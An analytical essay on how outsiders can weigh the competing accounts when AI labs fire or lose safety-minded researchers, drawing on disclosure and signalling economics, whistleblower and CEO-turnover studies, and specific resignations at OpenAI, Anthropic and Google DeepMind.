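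Shows of support can be just as predictable. In November 2023, after the board fired Altman, most of OpenAI's staff signed a letter calling on the board to resign. Aschenbrenner did not sign and has described pressure to sign. Thezvi argued that if employees expected trouble for refusing, the reported 95% support means little, because nobody can tell how many signers believed what they signed.

A company's refusal to comment on a firing is informative if it usually explains firings, but not if it never comments on them. Suppose a lab publicly explains 80% of its ordinary firings but only 30% of its retaliatory ones, because these are harder to explain. It would then stay silent after 20% of ordinary firings and 70% of retaliatory ones, making silence 3.5 times as likely after a retaliatory firing. An outsider can use this only if the lab has a record of earlier firings to compare, which few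 labs have.

### Does silence mean the company has something to hide?

Two economists published arguments in 1981 that seem to justify much more suspicion of silence. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a seller of boxes that each hold 0 to 100 apples. The seller knows the number and may stay silent, but may not lie. If a box has no label, buyers should conclude that it is empty, because a seller with even three apples would have gained by writing "at least three". By the same reasoning, they should read "at least six" as exactly six. Since buyers assume the lowest number that fits the label, the seller does best to state the full number.

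Milgrom reached the same conclusion for a salesman who can conceal facts about a product but cannot misreport them. If communication is free and the buyer can tell when the salesman is withholding information, the buyer assumes that information is very unfavourable, so the salesman's best response is to reveal everything.

By this argument, a lab that fired Ana and had overwhelming evidence against her would publish it. A lab with fairly good evidence would then have to publish too, or people would assume it had none. Eventually only labs with no case would stay silent, so staying silent would amount to admitting they had none.

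Grossman acknowledged that the argument fails when speaking is costly, and a small change to the apple example shows why. Suppose that every number of apples from 0 to 100 is equally likely, that buyers pay a dollar for each apple they expect, and that a label costs $10. A seller with 15 apples would keep only $5 after paying for the label. If boxes with 20 apples or fewer go unlabelled, buyers will expect an unlabelled box to hold 10 apples on average and will pay $10 for it, so this seller is better off without a label. Only sellers with more than 20 apples gain from a label. If a label cost $50, nobody would use one, and buyers would learn nothing from a missing label.

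Explaining a firing creates legal and other problems for a lab. The more serious these problems are, the more labs with good evidence will stay silent, just as labs with no evidence do. But the problems depend on what the lab would have to disclose. Publishing anonymous figures on past rule-breaking would cause few of them, so refusing to do that is more suspicious than refusing to publish Ana's file.

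The lecture notes *Disclosure models* (2025) add another exception for cases where the silent party has no information to disclose. This often applies to the employee. Korbak said OpenAI told him he was losing his job over how he communicated with METR, the nonprofit investigating a security incident for the company, but gave him no more details. If he does not say which message caused the trouble, he may not know.

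The apple argument also applies only to claims that someone can check. A buyer can count apples, but Grossman notes that a patient can't easily verify a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world. Outsiders can't easily check OpenAI's statement that the three researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" either, so it is closer to silence than to disclosure.

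Some firms stay quiet for reasons unrelated to bad news. Bond and Zeng (2018) study silence by firms that are unsure what their audience wants to hear. They cite research in which restaurants with the highest hygiene ratings did not disclose them, while others with relatively good ratings did, to stand out from worse competitors. A lab has several audiences, and news that it punishes leaks severely may please investors but alarm researchers it hopes to hire.

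However, people are not generally too suspicious of silence. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports an experiment in which players with private information could disclose it to other players. The informed players revealed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Many of the others were not sceptical enough about what was withheld, unless they got repeated feedback on their guesses. Outsiders almost never get such feedback about firings, since the full facts rarely come out. They may well trust silence too much when speaking would have been easy, even if the apple argument would make them too suspicious when speaking is hard.

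Aschenbrenner's case is a good test of these arguments. In June 2024 he said publicly that OpenAI had told him a memo about its security was the reason he was fired rather than just warned. More than a week later, thezvi pointed out that OpenAI had not denied this. A denial would have been much easier for the company than publishing its evidence, so its silence was some evidence for his account. But a week is a short time, and in July OpenAI told the New York Times that his security concerns had not led to his departure. OpenAI would probably have said that whether or not it was true, so the denial mostly cancelled the evidence from its earlier silence and added little evidence against his account.

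### Signals that cost something

Talking is easy, so outsiders often give more weight to what people sacrifice. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) explains when this is justified. In Spence's example, an employer cannot tell which applicants will produce work worth 1 and which will produce work worth 2. Education does not make anyone in the example more productive, but each unit of it costs the weaker applicants 1 and the stronger ones 0.5, perhaps because the stronger ones find studying easier.

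Suppose an employer pays 2 to everyone with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else, and that this much education costs a weaker applicant 1.5 and a stronger applicant 0.75. The weaker applicant would have only 0.5 left after studying and is better off taking the 1, while the stronger applicant would have 1.25 left and is better off studying. The employer can then tell them apart by their education. If education cost both the same, they would make the same choice and the employer would learn nothing. A sacrifice is therefore informative only if it is easier for people who have the quality than for people who just want to seem to have it.

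A resignation that costs someone their equity can pass this test. Sincere and insincere critics lose the same money, but Spence counts psychological costs too. Someone who thinks the lab is doing something dangerous suffers by staying, or by promising never to criticise it, in a way that someone who is merely bored does not. Daniel Kokotajlo made such a sacrifice when he refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement. In a statement that thezvi reproduces, he wrote that he and his wife had thought hard about it and decided that his freedom to speak mattered more than the equity. This is strong evidence that he meant what he said about OpenAI, but weaker evidence that he was right, because people also make sacrifices for mistaken beliefs.

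Spence uses "signal" for attributes a person can change, such as education, and "index" for those they can't, such as age. Ana's firing is more like an index, because the lab made the decision. Writing the memo was a costly signal if she knew the lab punished such memos, but not if she expected to be thanked.

A fired person also has a reputation to repair. Future employers will think better of someone who lost a job for warning about danger than of someone who lost it for mishandling secrets. That gives Ana a motive to allege retaliation whether or not it happened. A false allegation is hardly more difficult for her to make than a true one, so it fails Spence's test, unlike the resigner's lost equity. A resigner's reputation needs less repair, although some resigners gain fame or a better job from their criticism.

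But a fired person can still make choices afterwards that involve a sacrifice or a risk. OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner shortly before he would have received equity worth close to $1 million, and by his account it offered him the equity if he signed the exit documents. He refused, which suggests that he valued being able to speak. Ana could also publicly ask her lab to release the evidence against her. Asking would be easy if the evidence would clear her but reckless if it would not, unless she was sure that the lab would refuse.

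### What it means that someone stayed to argue

The economist Albert Hirschman wrote in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that dissatisfied members of an organisation can leave, which he called exit, or stay and try to change it, which he called voice. Loyalty makes people slower to leave and more willing to argue. Hirschman generally assumed that leaving had no drawbacks for a member unless loyalty held them back, while arguing took time and effort and might fail.

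A resignation in protest shows that the researcher no longer expected arguing to achieve enough, but not how much they had argued first. Some people object for two years before they leave, while others leave after one disappointing meeting. A researcher who argued until the lab fired them has tested its tolerance for longer, and presumably thought until the end that it might listen. If the lab fired them in retaliation, outsiders learn roughly how far a critic could go there. If the firing was really over a file, outsiders learn only that the critic had been able to argue up to that day, which is a point in the lab's favour.

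Staying at an AI lab is not always a sign of loyalty. A researcher who would lose a lot of unvested equity by leaving may stay for the money and argue because there is little else to do. Gehlbach's *A Formal Model of Exit and Voice* drops the assumption that people lose nothing by leaving. In his model, members give something up whether they use exit or voice, and the leadership can prevent exit by choosing policies that members like better. Voice gives members a share of what everyone gains when they stay.

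A lab that values a critic's work has a reason to bargain. It could strengthen the test, or explain to Ana why it won't. Firing her shows that the lab would rather lose her work than keep dealing with her, but it doesn't show whether the memo or the file was the reason. When a critic resigns, outsiders can't tell whether the leadership was glad to see them go or tried hard to keep them.

If the most worried researchers resign first, the lab will have fewer people left who might say something that gets them fired. A year without firings may then mean either that the lab tolerates criticism or simply that its critics have left.

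### Linked cases and missing cases

Outsiders can multiply likelihood ratios only if the events are independent, meaning that, for a given kind of lab, one event does not make another more probable. If the ratio for one firing is 4, three independent firings have a combined ratio of 4 × 4 × 4, or 64, which would raise the 30% chance of suppression to 96%. Multiplying would be a serious mistake for the three researchers OpenAI fired in October 2026, because the company attributed all three firings to the findings of an investigation, according to ABC News. If the investigation was unfair, that probably affected all three cases, and if it was sound, it may have been right about all three.

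Outsiders should treat the firing of three outspoken people after one inquiry as a single event, and ask how much more often it would happen at a lab that suppresses criticism than at another lab. The ratio may be above or below 4. Three colleagues who shared one document could have broken the same rule together, and an ordinary leak inquiry might well find that. The firings would look more suspicious if the three had done quite different things and had little in common except their criticism.

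The same caution applies to testimony. Korbak, Wang and Balesni's joint letter is weaker evidence than three separately written accounts would have been, although each of them could confirm different facts. A dozen news stories that repeat the letter and OpenAI's reply add no evidence. A firing in one year and a critical resignation from an unrelated team in another are closer to independent. With the first set of rates, they have a combined ratio of 8, which raises the chance from 30% to 77%.

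Outsiders also see only some departures. A fired researcher may accept a settlement and say nothing, and a researcher who leaves on good terms rarely makes the news. The relevant rates are therefore those of public departures. In the first example, the suppressing lab fired 4 in 100 outspoken researchers a year, and the other lab fired 1 in 100. If the suppressing lab paid three of those four to keep quiet, and the other lab's firing always became public, each lab would have 1 public firing per 100 outspoken researchers a year. The ratio would fall from 4:1 to 1:1, and news of a firing would not help outsiders judge which kind of lab it came from.

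This selection effect can also work the other way, because people fired for something embarrassing have good reason to keep it quiet. If only a quarter of ordinary firings became public but all the retaliatory ones did, the ratio would rise from 4 to as much as 16. The figure of 16 assumes that every firing at the suppressing lab is retaliatory and that nobody settles, but it shows how much the ratio depends on firings that never become public. Critical resignations have the same problem, since OpenAI's old exit terms kept some former employees' criticisms out of any count.

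### Which side deserves more trust?

The company has seen much more of the evidence. It has the results of its investigation, knows how it treated others who broke the same rule and can read managers' messages about the decision. People fired for carelessness would also naturally prefer to think they were fired for courage. Firing a known critic also brings a lab bad publicity, may lead to a lawsuit and can frighten away recruits, so a lab that does it anyway may well have a strong reason. If the lab makes a specific accusation in public, its lawyers have probably checked that it can support the claim.

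Labs also have good reasons for strict secrecy. In remarks that thezvi quotes, Joshua Achiam of OpenAI argued against the "Right to Warn" letter in June 2024. He said researchers had always been free to discuss the dangers of AI in public, with the support of the labs' leaders, as long as they respected "one red line" by not sharing confidential information. He added that confidential details from a leading lab can be dangerous in the wrong hands, even if the person who discloses them means well. If he is right about how labs behave, a lab can fire someone for a breach of confidence and still be quite tolerant of criticism.

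Thezvi doubted that there was only one red line, and noted that OpenAI's current employees did not speak in public as though they were free to do so. Someone defending the employee can also argue that the company's better view of the evidence is a problem, because the company chooses what to look for and what to release. It can search until it finds a breach, describe it in a phrase that nobody can check, and keep the comparison with other employees secret. The employee was in the meetings, and often risks savings and career by speaking. A detailed account with names and dates also gives the company many chances to prove it false, while a vague accusation gives the employee few.

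If a lab makes a specific, checkable accusation that an employee broke a rule, outsiders should usually believe it, since the lab probably has the records and would be foolish to invent them. They should give much less weight to the lab's claim that it fired the employee for breaking the rule, because a lab that had retaliated would say the same. The employee is a good witness to what managers told them before the firing, but can only guess at what managers said in private.

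## What do firings and resignations outside AI show about stated reasons?

The firing rates in Ana's example had to be invented, but researchers have measured comparable things for corporate whistleblowers, chief executives, laid-off workers and auditors. In these groups, the stated reason for a departure is often a poor guide to the real one. The best-known figures on retaliation also depend heavily on which cases researchers could see.

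### Whistleblowers who exposed fraud

In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, a 2009 working paper published in the Journal of Finance the following year, Dyck, Morse and Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds from 1996 to 2004 at US companies with more than $750 million in assets. They drew the cases from shareholder lawsuits, excluding suits that looked frivolous, and read about 800 news articles on each case to find out who had first brought the alleged fraud to light.

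Employees blew the whistle in 27 cases, and in 17 of these the whistleblower's name was public. In 14 of the 17 (82%), the whistleblowers lost their jobs, quit under duress or had their responsibilities changed significantly.

With so few cases, one case changes the result by six percentage points. In the paper's introduction, the employees "allege" this treatment, but a later passage states it as fact. The 14 cases include Weston Smith, a HealthSouth executive who received a 27-month prison sentence, and Carl Vogel, the chief executive of ICG. Vogel resigned a few months into the job while forcing the company to reveal its misconduct, and was running another company within a year. Retaliation is not the obvious explanation for either departure.

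The order of events is also uncertain in five of the 17 cases, which involved wrongful-dismissal suits. Dyck and colleagues could not tell whether the company fired the employee for complaining internally or the employee exposed the fraud in revenge for being fired. The study also has no comparison with other employees of the same companies, some of whom would have lost their jobs in the scandal anyway.

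The paper does make that comparison for auditors, the outside accountants who check a company's books. Half of the 16 auditors who exposed a client's fraud lost the client in the same year or shortly afterwards. When someone else exposed the fraud, about 15% of auditors lost the client, compared with 5% among large companies in general. Sixteen is a small number, but the gap between 50% and 15% is much better evidence that whistleblowers suffer for speaking up than the 82% is, because the auditors in both groups had clients whose fraud was exposed.

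### Employees who complained of retaliation

Official complaints seem to show the opposite. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protects employees of listed companies from retaliation for reporting fraud. Employees complain first to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), part of the US Department of Labor. The standard of proof is as favourable to them as the one California uses for its own whistleblowers.

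*Unfulfilled Expectations* (Moberly, 2007) examined every decision from the act's first three years, not just the published ones. OSHA found for the employee in 13 of the 361 complaints it resolved, or 3.6%. At the next stage, administrative law judges found for the employee in 6 of 93 cases.

Most of these employees lost without anyone deciding whether the company had retaliated. OSHA rejected about two thirds of cases on legal grounds, and the judges rejected 95%. Some employees had missed the 90-day deadline, some worked for a private subsidiary of a listed company, and some had reported fraud that did not specifically concern securities. When OSHA considered whether the report had led to the punishment, employees won 10.7% of the time. Before the judges they won 55.6% of the time, although the judges reached that question in very few cases. Moberly argues that OSHA was misapplying the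 standard of proof. The study cannot include disputes settled before anyone filed a complaint, and it relies on the reasons officials wrote down.

Later counts look similar. By the end of June 2010, the Department of Labor had upheld 25 Sarbanes-Oxley claims and dismissed 1,066, according to the Center for Public Integrity (2010). Poor investigations were part of the problem. The department's inspector general found that about 80% of OSHA's whistleblower investigations in the year to October 2009 had failed to meet at least one of eight essential requirements, according to Safety+Health's *OIG report criticizes OSHA's whistleblower program*. The dismissal of a claim under such a process is weak evidence that the employer's stated reason was true.

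The newest official figures list settlements separately, and they change how the outcomes look overall. The table totals the Sarbanes-Oxley outcomes OSHA reports for fiscal years 2018 to 2023. In May 2026, OSHA's statistics page still listed 2023 first.

| Outcome, 2018 to 2023 | Complaints | Share |
|---|---|---|
| OSHA upheld the complaint | 9 | 1% |
| The two sides settled | 156 | 19% |
| OSHA dismissed the complaint | 466 | 58% |
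| The employee moved the case to federal court | 89 | 11% |
| The employee withdrew the complaint | 83 | 10% |

About 17 complaints ended in a settlement for every one that OSHA upheld. In 2023, it upheld 2 of 114 complaints, and 17 others ended in settlements. The agency counts settlements as positive outcomes for the employee, but a settlement does not establish retaliation, because a company may pay to avoid a case it expects to win. Still, employees get something much more often than the share of upheld complaints suggests.

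### Why both figures can be right

The 82% and the 3.6% describe different groups of people, so they do not contradict each other. An example with invented numbers shows how both could arise from the same workplaces.

Suppose 1,000 employees raise a serious concern in one year, and their employers punish 50 of them. Of those 50, 20 go on to expose a fraud in public, since they have little left to lose. Of the other 950, only 5 do, because most of them got an answer they could accept. A researcher who studied only the 25 public whistleblowers would find that employers had punished 80% of them, even though employers punished only 5% of everyone who raised a concern.

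Suppose that 20 of the 50 have such good evidence that their employers settle before they file a complaint. The other 30 complain to the government, as do 70 people who lost their jobs for ordinary reasons but suspect retaliation. If officials reject two thirds of all complaints over deadlines and similar matters, about 10 of the 30 genuine ones remain. If officials then find enough proof in 4 of those, employees win 4% of the 100 complaints, although 30% were genuine.

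So neither study measures how often employers punish people who raise concerns. An outsider would get a badly wrong answer from the odds calculation by using 82% as the rate at which AI labs fire their critics, or 3.6% as the share of fired critics who are telling the truth.

Money also affects who speaks up. People who expose fraud against the US government can claim 15 to 30% of what it recovers, and three of the whistleblowers in the fraud study won $35 million, $35 million and $70 million. Dyck and colleagues found that employees exposed 41% of the frauds in healthcare, where such claims are common, against 14% in other industries. A researcher who exposes a weak safety test at an AI lab usually can't expect such a reward. The AI researchers who speak publicly are therefore likely to be a more unusual group, with stronger convictions or less to lose, and their experience may not be typical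 of their quieter colleagues.

### Chief executives who "resign"

Jenter and Lewellen (2020), in *Performance-induced CEO turnover*, point out that companies do not have to reveal the true reason for a chief executive's departure, and that both the board and the executive usually want a forced departure to look voluntary. Calling it voluntary may also let the executive keep a retirement and severance package, according to research quoted by Gentry, Harrison and colleagues (2021) in *A database of CEO turnover and dismissal in S&P 1500 firms, 2000–2018*.

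Researchers therefore use rules to decide which departures to count as forced. Robert Parrino published the most widely used set in 1997. A departure counts as forced if the press reports that the board fired the executive or pushed them out, or that they left over policy differences. For executives under 60, it also counts as forced if the company gives no reason such as death, poor health or a new job, or if it announces a retirement less than six months ahead. The researcher can reclassify such a case as voluntary if press coverage gives a convincing explanation unrelated to the company. Because the second rule covers only executives under 60, a board can quietly push out an older one without the departure counting as forced.

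Gentry and colleagues relied on human readers instead. Student coders and a data-collection company read news coverage and regulatory filings for 4,141 departures and sorted them into eight categories, including illness, retirement and two kinds of dismissal. They recorded 870 dismissals for job performance and 153 for personal conduct, together about a quarter of the total. The coders assumed that a departure was voluntary unless they found enough evidence against it, so they probably missed some firings. The team has since extended the collection under the title *Open Sourced Database for CEO Dismissal 1992-2023* (2021).

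When Gentry and colleagues compared their results with three datasets from earlier published studies, the datasets disagreed about whether a departure was a dismissal in 10 to 25% of cases. One recorded Ray Irani's exit as chief executive of Occidental Petroleum as voluntary, since he was 75 and stayed on as executive chairman. But large investors had been demanding change, and Gentry and colleagues consider it a negotiated ouster. Another dataset wrongly recorded Julian Day's exit from Sears as a dismissal, although the company was doing well and he stayed on the board for another 17 months. These companies were among the largest in the United States and had years of press coverage, while outsiders have far less information when a researcher leaves an AI lab.

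Jenter and Lewellen avoided classifying individual departures at all. They reasoned that chief executives whose companies do very well leave for reasons unrelated to performance, such as age. If executives of struggling companies leave more often, poor performance must explain the difference, whatever the announcements say. In its simpler version, their estimate is:

rate caused by poor performance = (rate at this level of performance − rate at the best companies) ÷ (1 − rate at the best companies)

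In one version of their model, 7.7% of chief executives left each year in the best-performing tenth of cases and 18.7% in the worst-performing tenth. Dividing the 11-percentage-point difference by 0.923, to allow for executives who would have left anyway, gives a rate of about 12% a year for departures due to poor performance.

The main sample covered 2,727 departures between 1993 and 2011. Depending on the method, poor performance caused 38 to 55% of them, whereas typical studies classify only 13 to 21% of departures as forced. Departures classified as voluntary under Parrino's rules were about twice as common among the worst performers (13.7% a year) as among the best (6.8%), and 41% of these voluntary departures looked more likely than not to have resulted from poor performance.

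The 41% of apparently voluntary departures will include some executives who gave up on their own when things went badly, so it doesn't show how many were secretly fired. Jenter and Lewellen deliberately count both kinds of departure. Their method also leaves out firings over personal scandals, and it estimates how common a cause is but can't prove why any one executive left. The commercial data firm exechange instead scores each departure from 0 (almost certainly voluntary) to 10 (openly forced), as its *CEO ousters hit near-record high in 2025* explains. The scores for 2017 to 2021 were spread fairly evenly across the scale, with many departures in the middle, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *What Does CEO Turnover Data Tell Us About Succession Planning?* (2022).

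An AI lab could adapt Jenter and Lewellen's approach by comparing how often researchers leave after raising a safety concern with how often similar colleagues leave who have not raised one. A much higher rate among those who raised concerns would be a warning sign, even if every departure had a friendly announcement. It would not prove retaliation, since people who raise concerns may already be unhappy and more likely to leave. But the comparison would include researchers who resign after losing their projects, whom a count of firings would miss. Outsiders cannot make this comparison because labs do not publish who raised concerns.

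Investors' reactions are not a reliable guide to what a firing means either. John, Liu and colleagues (2020) studied 1,419 announcements in *Voluntary or Forced CEO Turnover?* and found that the market tends to react negatively to forced departures. Gentry and colleagues, however, reviewed earlier management research and report that outsiders tend to react positively to dismissals. Both reactions make sense, because a firing shows that the board saw a problem and that it acted. A firing at an AI lab is ambiguous in the same way, and people who read about it may take it as a sign of either poor security or strict enforcement.

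### Workers whom the employer chose to lay off

In *Layoffs and Lemons* (1991), Robert Gibbons and Lawrence Katz studied how employers interpret a worker's earlier job loss. Employers may suspect that a laid-off worker was among the least productive if the previous employer chose whom to lay off, but a plant closing reveals nothing about any particular worker because everyone loses their job. They tested this with US government surveys of displaced workers from 1984 and 1986.

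One study found that white-collar workers who were selectively laid off earned less in their next jobs and stayed unemployed longer than those whose plant had closed. The difference was much weaker for blue-collar workers, whose employers had less choice about whom to lay off because they more often had to follow seniority. The study relied on workers' own accounts of why they lost their jobs. Plants that close may also differ from those that lay people off, for instance in size, which could account for some of the gap.

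The reasoning applies to AI labs, with one complication. If a lab closes a whole safety team and nobody moves elsewhere in the company, outsiders learn about the lab's priorities but nothing about the individual researchers. If it keeps eight of ten people, its choice reflects an opinion of the other two. Gibbons and Katz assumed that this opinion would be about the quality of their work, but a lab might equally be laying off the two who complained most. Future employers who take the layoff as a sign of low ability would then unknowingly add to the punishment.

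### Rules that put both sides on the record

US securities rules give auditors and company directors an unusual chance to answer the company's account of their departure in public. When a listed company changes its auditor, it has four business days to file Form 8-K, which companies use to announce important events. Item 4.01 of the form requires the company to state whether the auditor resigned or was dismissed, and to describe any serious disagreement over accounting or the audit during the previous two financial years. The company must also give the auditor a copy of these disclosures, ask for a letter saying whether the auditor agrees with them, and file that letter.

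This rule let Dyck and colleagues establish who had ended the relationship. They note that this isn't possible in studies of ordinary employees. In the vast majority of their fraud cases where the auditor changed, the company had initiated the change. But a company that dismisses its auditor without a reportable disagreement does not have to explain why, and the auditor's letter often only confirms the company's statement.

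Investors tend to take an auditor's resignation as worse news than a dismissal. Wells and Loudder found in *The Market Effects of Auditor Resignations* (1997) that share prices fell when companies announced that their auditor had resigned, while studies of dismissals have found weaker and less consistent reactions. A company may dismiss an auditor just to pay lower fees. An auditor who resigns gives up a paying client after seeing its books, and may be doing so to avoid a later lawsuit. A researcher who quits after seeing a lab's unpublished test results is in a similar position. But researchers rarely face legal liability for staying, and many have attractive offers from other labs, so their resignations are more likely than an auditor's to have an innocent explanation.

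Item 5.02 of the same form covers directors and certain senior officers. If a director resigns over a disagreement about the company's operations, policies or practices, and an executive officer knows of the disagreement, the company must briefly describe it. The company must also file any letter the director wrote about the circumstances and give the director a chance to respond to its description. When a chief executive, finance chief or other covered officer leaves, the company must announce the departure and its date but does not have to give the reason.

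Anthropic has been subject to these rules since it went public on 19 November 2026 (Associated Press, *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*, 2026). If one of its directors resigned over the company's safety policy, the public would normally learn what the disagreement was about and could read the director's answer. If Anthropic fired an ordinary safety researcher for raising the same objection, it would not have to file anything under Item 5.02.

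Any lab could still choose to follow the auditors' procedure by stating who ended the employment, showing the researcher the statement in advance and publishing the researcher's reply beside it. The researcher would need permission to discuss the disagreement, and the lab might have to remove details about an unreleased model. Even a short reply confirming or denying that the researcher had broken a rule would give outsiders more information than they usually get.

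## What have resignations from AI labs revealed, and did the claims hold up?

Securities rules do not require AI labs to explain why an ordinary researcher resigned, but several researchers who left between 2024 and 2026 published their own reasons. Some of their claims were specific enough to check against later evidence, which makes those resignations useful to compare with the firings.

### Two resignations from OpenAI in 2024

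Daniel Kokotajlo had worked on AI governance at OpenAI for about two years when he resigned in April 2024. He wrote that he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly around the time it built artificial general intelligence. He refused to sign the exit agreement, even though this put at risk equity that made up about 85% of his family's wealth. OpenAI withdrew its threat to take the equity in May, so he did not lose it.

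Nobody could check in 2024 whether Kokotajlo was right about OpenAI's future behaviour, but some of his other claims were easier to test. Within weeks, leaked documents confirmed what he had revealed about the exit terms. In June 2024 he told the New York Times that Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had tested an unreleased version of GPT-4 in India without approval from the companies' joint safety board. Microsoft first denied that the tests had used OpenAI's models, then confirmed that they had included an early version of GPT-4. Kokotajlo knew about the tests only from colleagues, but he had named the product, the country and the missing approval, so Microsoft could check its own records.

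He was still warning about OpenAI in October 2026, when he testified at a New York City Council hearing on AI. According to *‘More likely than not that humanity loses control’* (Stan, 2026), he said labs were poor at spotting misaligned AI, meaning AI with goals its developers did not intend, and were getting worse. His example was the break-in at Hugging Face, which he said OpenAI took days to discover. The incident fits his original worry. But he had left OpenAI more than two years earlier, so his time there gave him little knowledge of how it ran its tests in 2026.

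When Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in May 2024, he wrote that his Superalignment team had sometimes struggled to get enough computing power, and that safety had taken second place to new products. The team was supposed to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Altman agreed that OpenAI had a lot more to do. Leike joined Anthropic, a competitor, less than two weeks after resigning. What he gave up financially by leaving OpenAI is not public.

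Leike gave no figures, but when OpenAI announced the team in July 2023, it had promised to dedicate 20% of the computing power it had secured to date, over the next four years, to the problem of controlling superintelligence. Four days after Leike's post, Fortune reported that the team had never come close to getting 20%. About half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Fortune that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down requests for more computing power.

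Fortune's sources also said that OpenAI had never explained how it would calculate the 20%. If it had secured 100 units of computing power by July 2023, the promise would come to 20 units, or 5 a year if spread evenly over four years. If the company was using 200 units a year by 2025, its safety researchers could receive their full 5 units that year and still have only 2.5% of the total. OpenAI could also have left most of the 20 units for the last two years. A team that expected a fifth of the company's computing power would have been badly disappointed either way.

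In the summer of 2024, after US senators asked about the promise, OpenAI answered that the promise had always covered safety work across the whole company, not just one team. OpenAI had originally promised the computing power to a problem rather than to a team. But that problem was controlling superintelligence, and "safety" can also include routine work such as stopping a chatbot from giving dangerous advice. OpenAI published no figures with its answer that would let anyone check whether it had kept even the broader promise.

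Leike's claim has held up well, since several other people described the same shortage and Altman did not dispute it. It is less certain whether OpenAI broke its promise, because the four years do not end until July 2027 and the company can choose among several readings of the promise. OpenAI dissolved the team within days of Leike's departure, too early to settle the question.

### A general warning and a specific objection

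Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, and Zoë Hitzig, the OpenAI researcher who objected to advertising, both resigned on 9 February 2026. Newspapers often mentioned them together, but Hitzig's statement is much more useful to outsiders than Sharma's.

Sharma wrote in a public letter that the world was in peril from AI, biological weapons and a series of connected crises. He said he had repeatedly seen how hard it was, for himself and for Anthropic, to let values govern actions, and that he was thinking of studying poetry. Anthropic thanked him for his work and told CNN that he had not been its head of safety. Sharma did not describe any decision he thought was wrong, so the company had no specific claim to answer.

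Some later events seem to support Sharma's letter, and others seem to contradict it. That same month, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped a promise not to train more powerful models unless it could guarantee adequate safeguards in advance. This could be an example of the pressure Sharma meant. Two days later, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models without limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, even though the government had threatened to punish it. That looks like a company acting on its values. Sharma had not said which values were under pressure, so outsiders cannot tell from either event whether he was right.

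Hitzig resigned on the day OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT. In her New York Times essay, she argued that people had told ChatGPT about their illnesses, relationships and religious beliefs because they thought it had no hidden purpose, and that advertising based on those conversations could manipulate them in ways nobody yet understood. She did not argue that advertising was wrong in itself. She expected the first advertisements to follow OpenAI's published rules but worried that the company would later have strong financial reasons to relax them.

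Outsiders could immediately confirm that the advertising test existed, and they can follow whether Hitzig's prediction comes true. OpenAI had promised in January 2026 to label advertisements, keep them from influencing ChatGPT's answers and keep users' conversations private from advertisers. Her prediction will look stronger if OpenAI drops any of these rules, and weaker if it keeps them for years while advertising income grows. She also proposed other ways to fund ChatGPT, such as charging businesses more to subsidise free users, so readers could judge whether OpenAI had a realistic alternative.

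### Alex Turner and Google's Pentagon agreement

The most detailed account of a resignation comes from Alex Turner, a research scientist who left Google DeepMind on 9 June 2026. *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026) describes the several months he spent trying to stop Google from letting the Pentagon use its AI for any lawful purpose. He wanted a contract that ruled out using AI for bulk profiling of people or for weapons that choose and attack targets without human control.

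In February Turner emailed three of Google's top executives about the company's work for immigration authorities, and none replied. He then helped gather about 250 signatures on a petition asking Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, to oppose any Pentagon deal without such limits. Dean had signed a public pledge in 2018 not to support lethal autonomous weapons. Turner had lunch with him in March, hoping Dean would threaten to resign. Senior managers kept telling Turner that Google would not sign an "all lawful use" deal, but he wrote a memo explaining why he thought it would.

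Turner also wrote a 25-page proposal with contract wording and a review body that would report to the chief scientist. On 1 April he sent it to Demis Hassabis, then DeepMind's chief executive, who told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate it. By Turner's account, they passed him to junior colleagues and then stopped answering. Google signed the agreement on 27 April, and Turner learned of it from a group chat shortly before midnight.

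Other sources support much of this. Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026) reports that a Google spokesperson confirmed the company had amended its Pentagon contract. The agreement said the AI "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. In *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026), legal experts said this wording did not bind the Pentagon. The Next Web's *Google signed the Pentagon’s classified AI deal* also calls the limits advisory and adds that the government can request changes to the safety settings.

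Turner's claim that Google accepted weaker terms than OpenAI also has support, though less of it. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, told Nolan that OpenAI's contract seemed to guarantee some protection against domestic surveillance and that Google's did not. He added that OpenAI had published only part of its contract and that the rest might undermine the guarantee.

Google told its staff in a memo that it "proudly" worked with the US military. Hassabis had argued in an interview that the world had become more dangerous and that companies needed to work with governments. These are arguments for the agreement, and they don't contradict anything Turner reported about how Google reached it. An anonymous DeepMind researcher who spoke to Nolan also said that Google had never clearly told its staff about the deal.

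The weakest parts of Turner's account concern what other people did in private. He did not quote private conversations without permission, and he told readers to give less weight to his descriptions of them because readers could not check them. He infers that Dean never threatened to resign, because he would have expected a threat to produce at least one binding limit in the contract. Turner acknowledges that this is a guess. Google might have refused Dean too, and Dean's later departure does not show whether he had threatened to resign. Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) reported in August that Dean was leaving to start a company in which Google would invest, and that Hassabis would become DeepMind's chairman. The article links the changes to Google's struggle to keep up with OpenAI and Anthropic.

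Turner's accounts also differ slightly. Stan reports that Turner, testifying under subpoena at the New York hearing, said Google had signed while senior policy staff were still reviewing his proposal. In *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, Turner writes that the senior staff never got back to him after junior colleagues had made a first review. Both could be true if he never learned whether the review had ended. Google's internal messages would show what happened, but they are not public.

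Turner resigned without another job lined up. He says he turned down an approach from OpenAI's safety team and was unemployed when he published his account. He also reported, in Google's favor, that it had dropped out of a Pentagon contest to develop drone swarms after an internal ethics review. A writer who only wanted to damage the company would probably have left that out.

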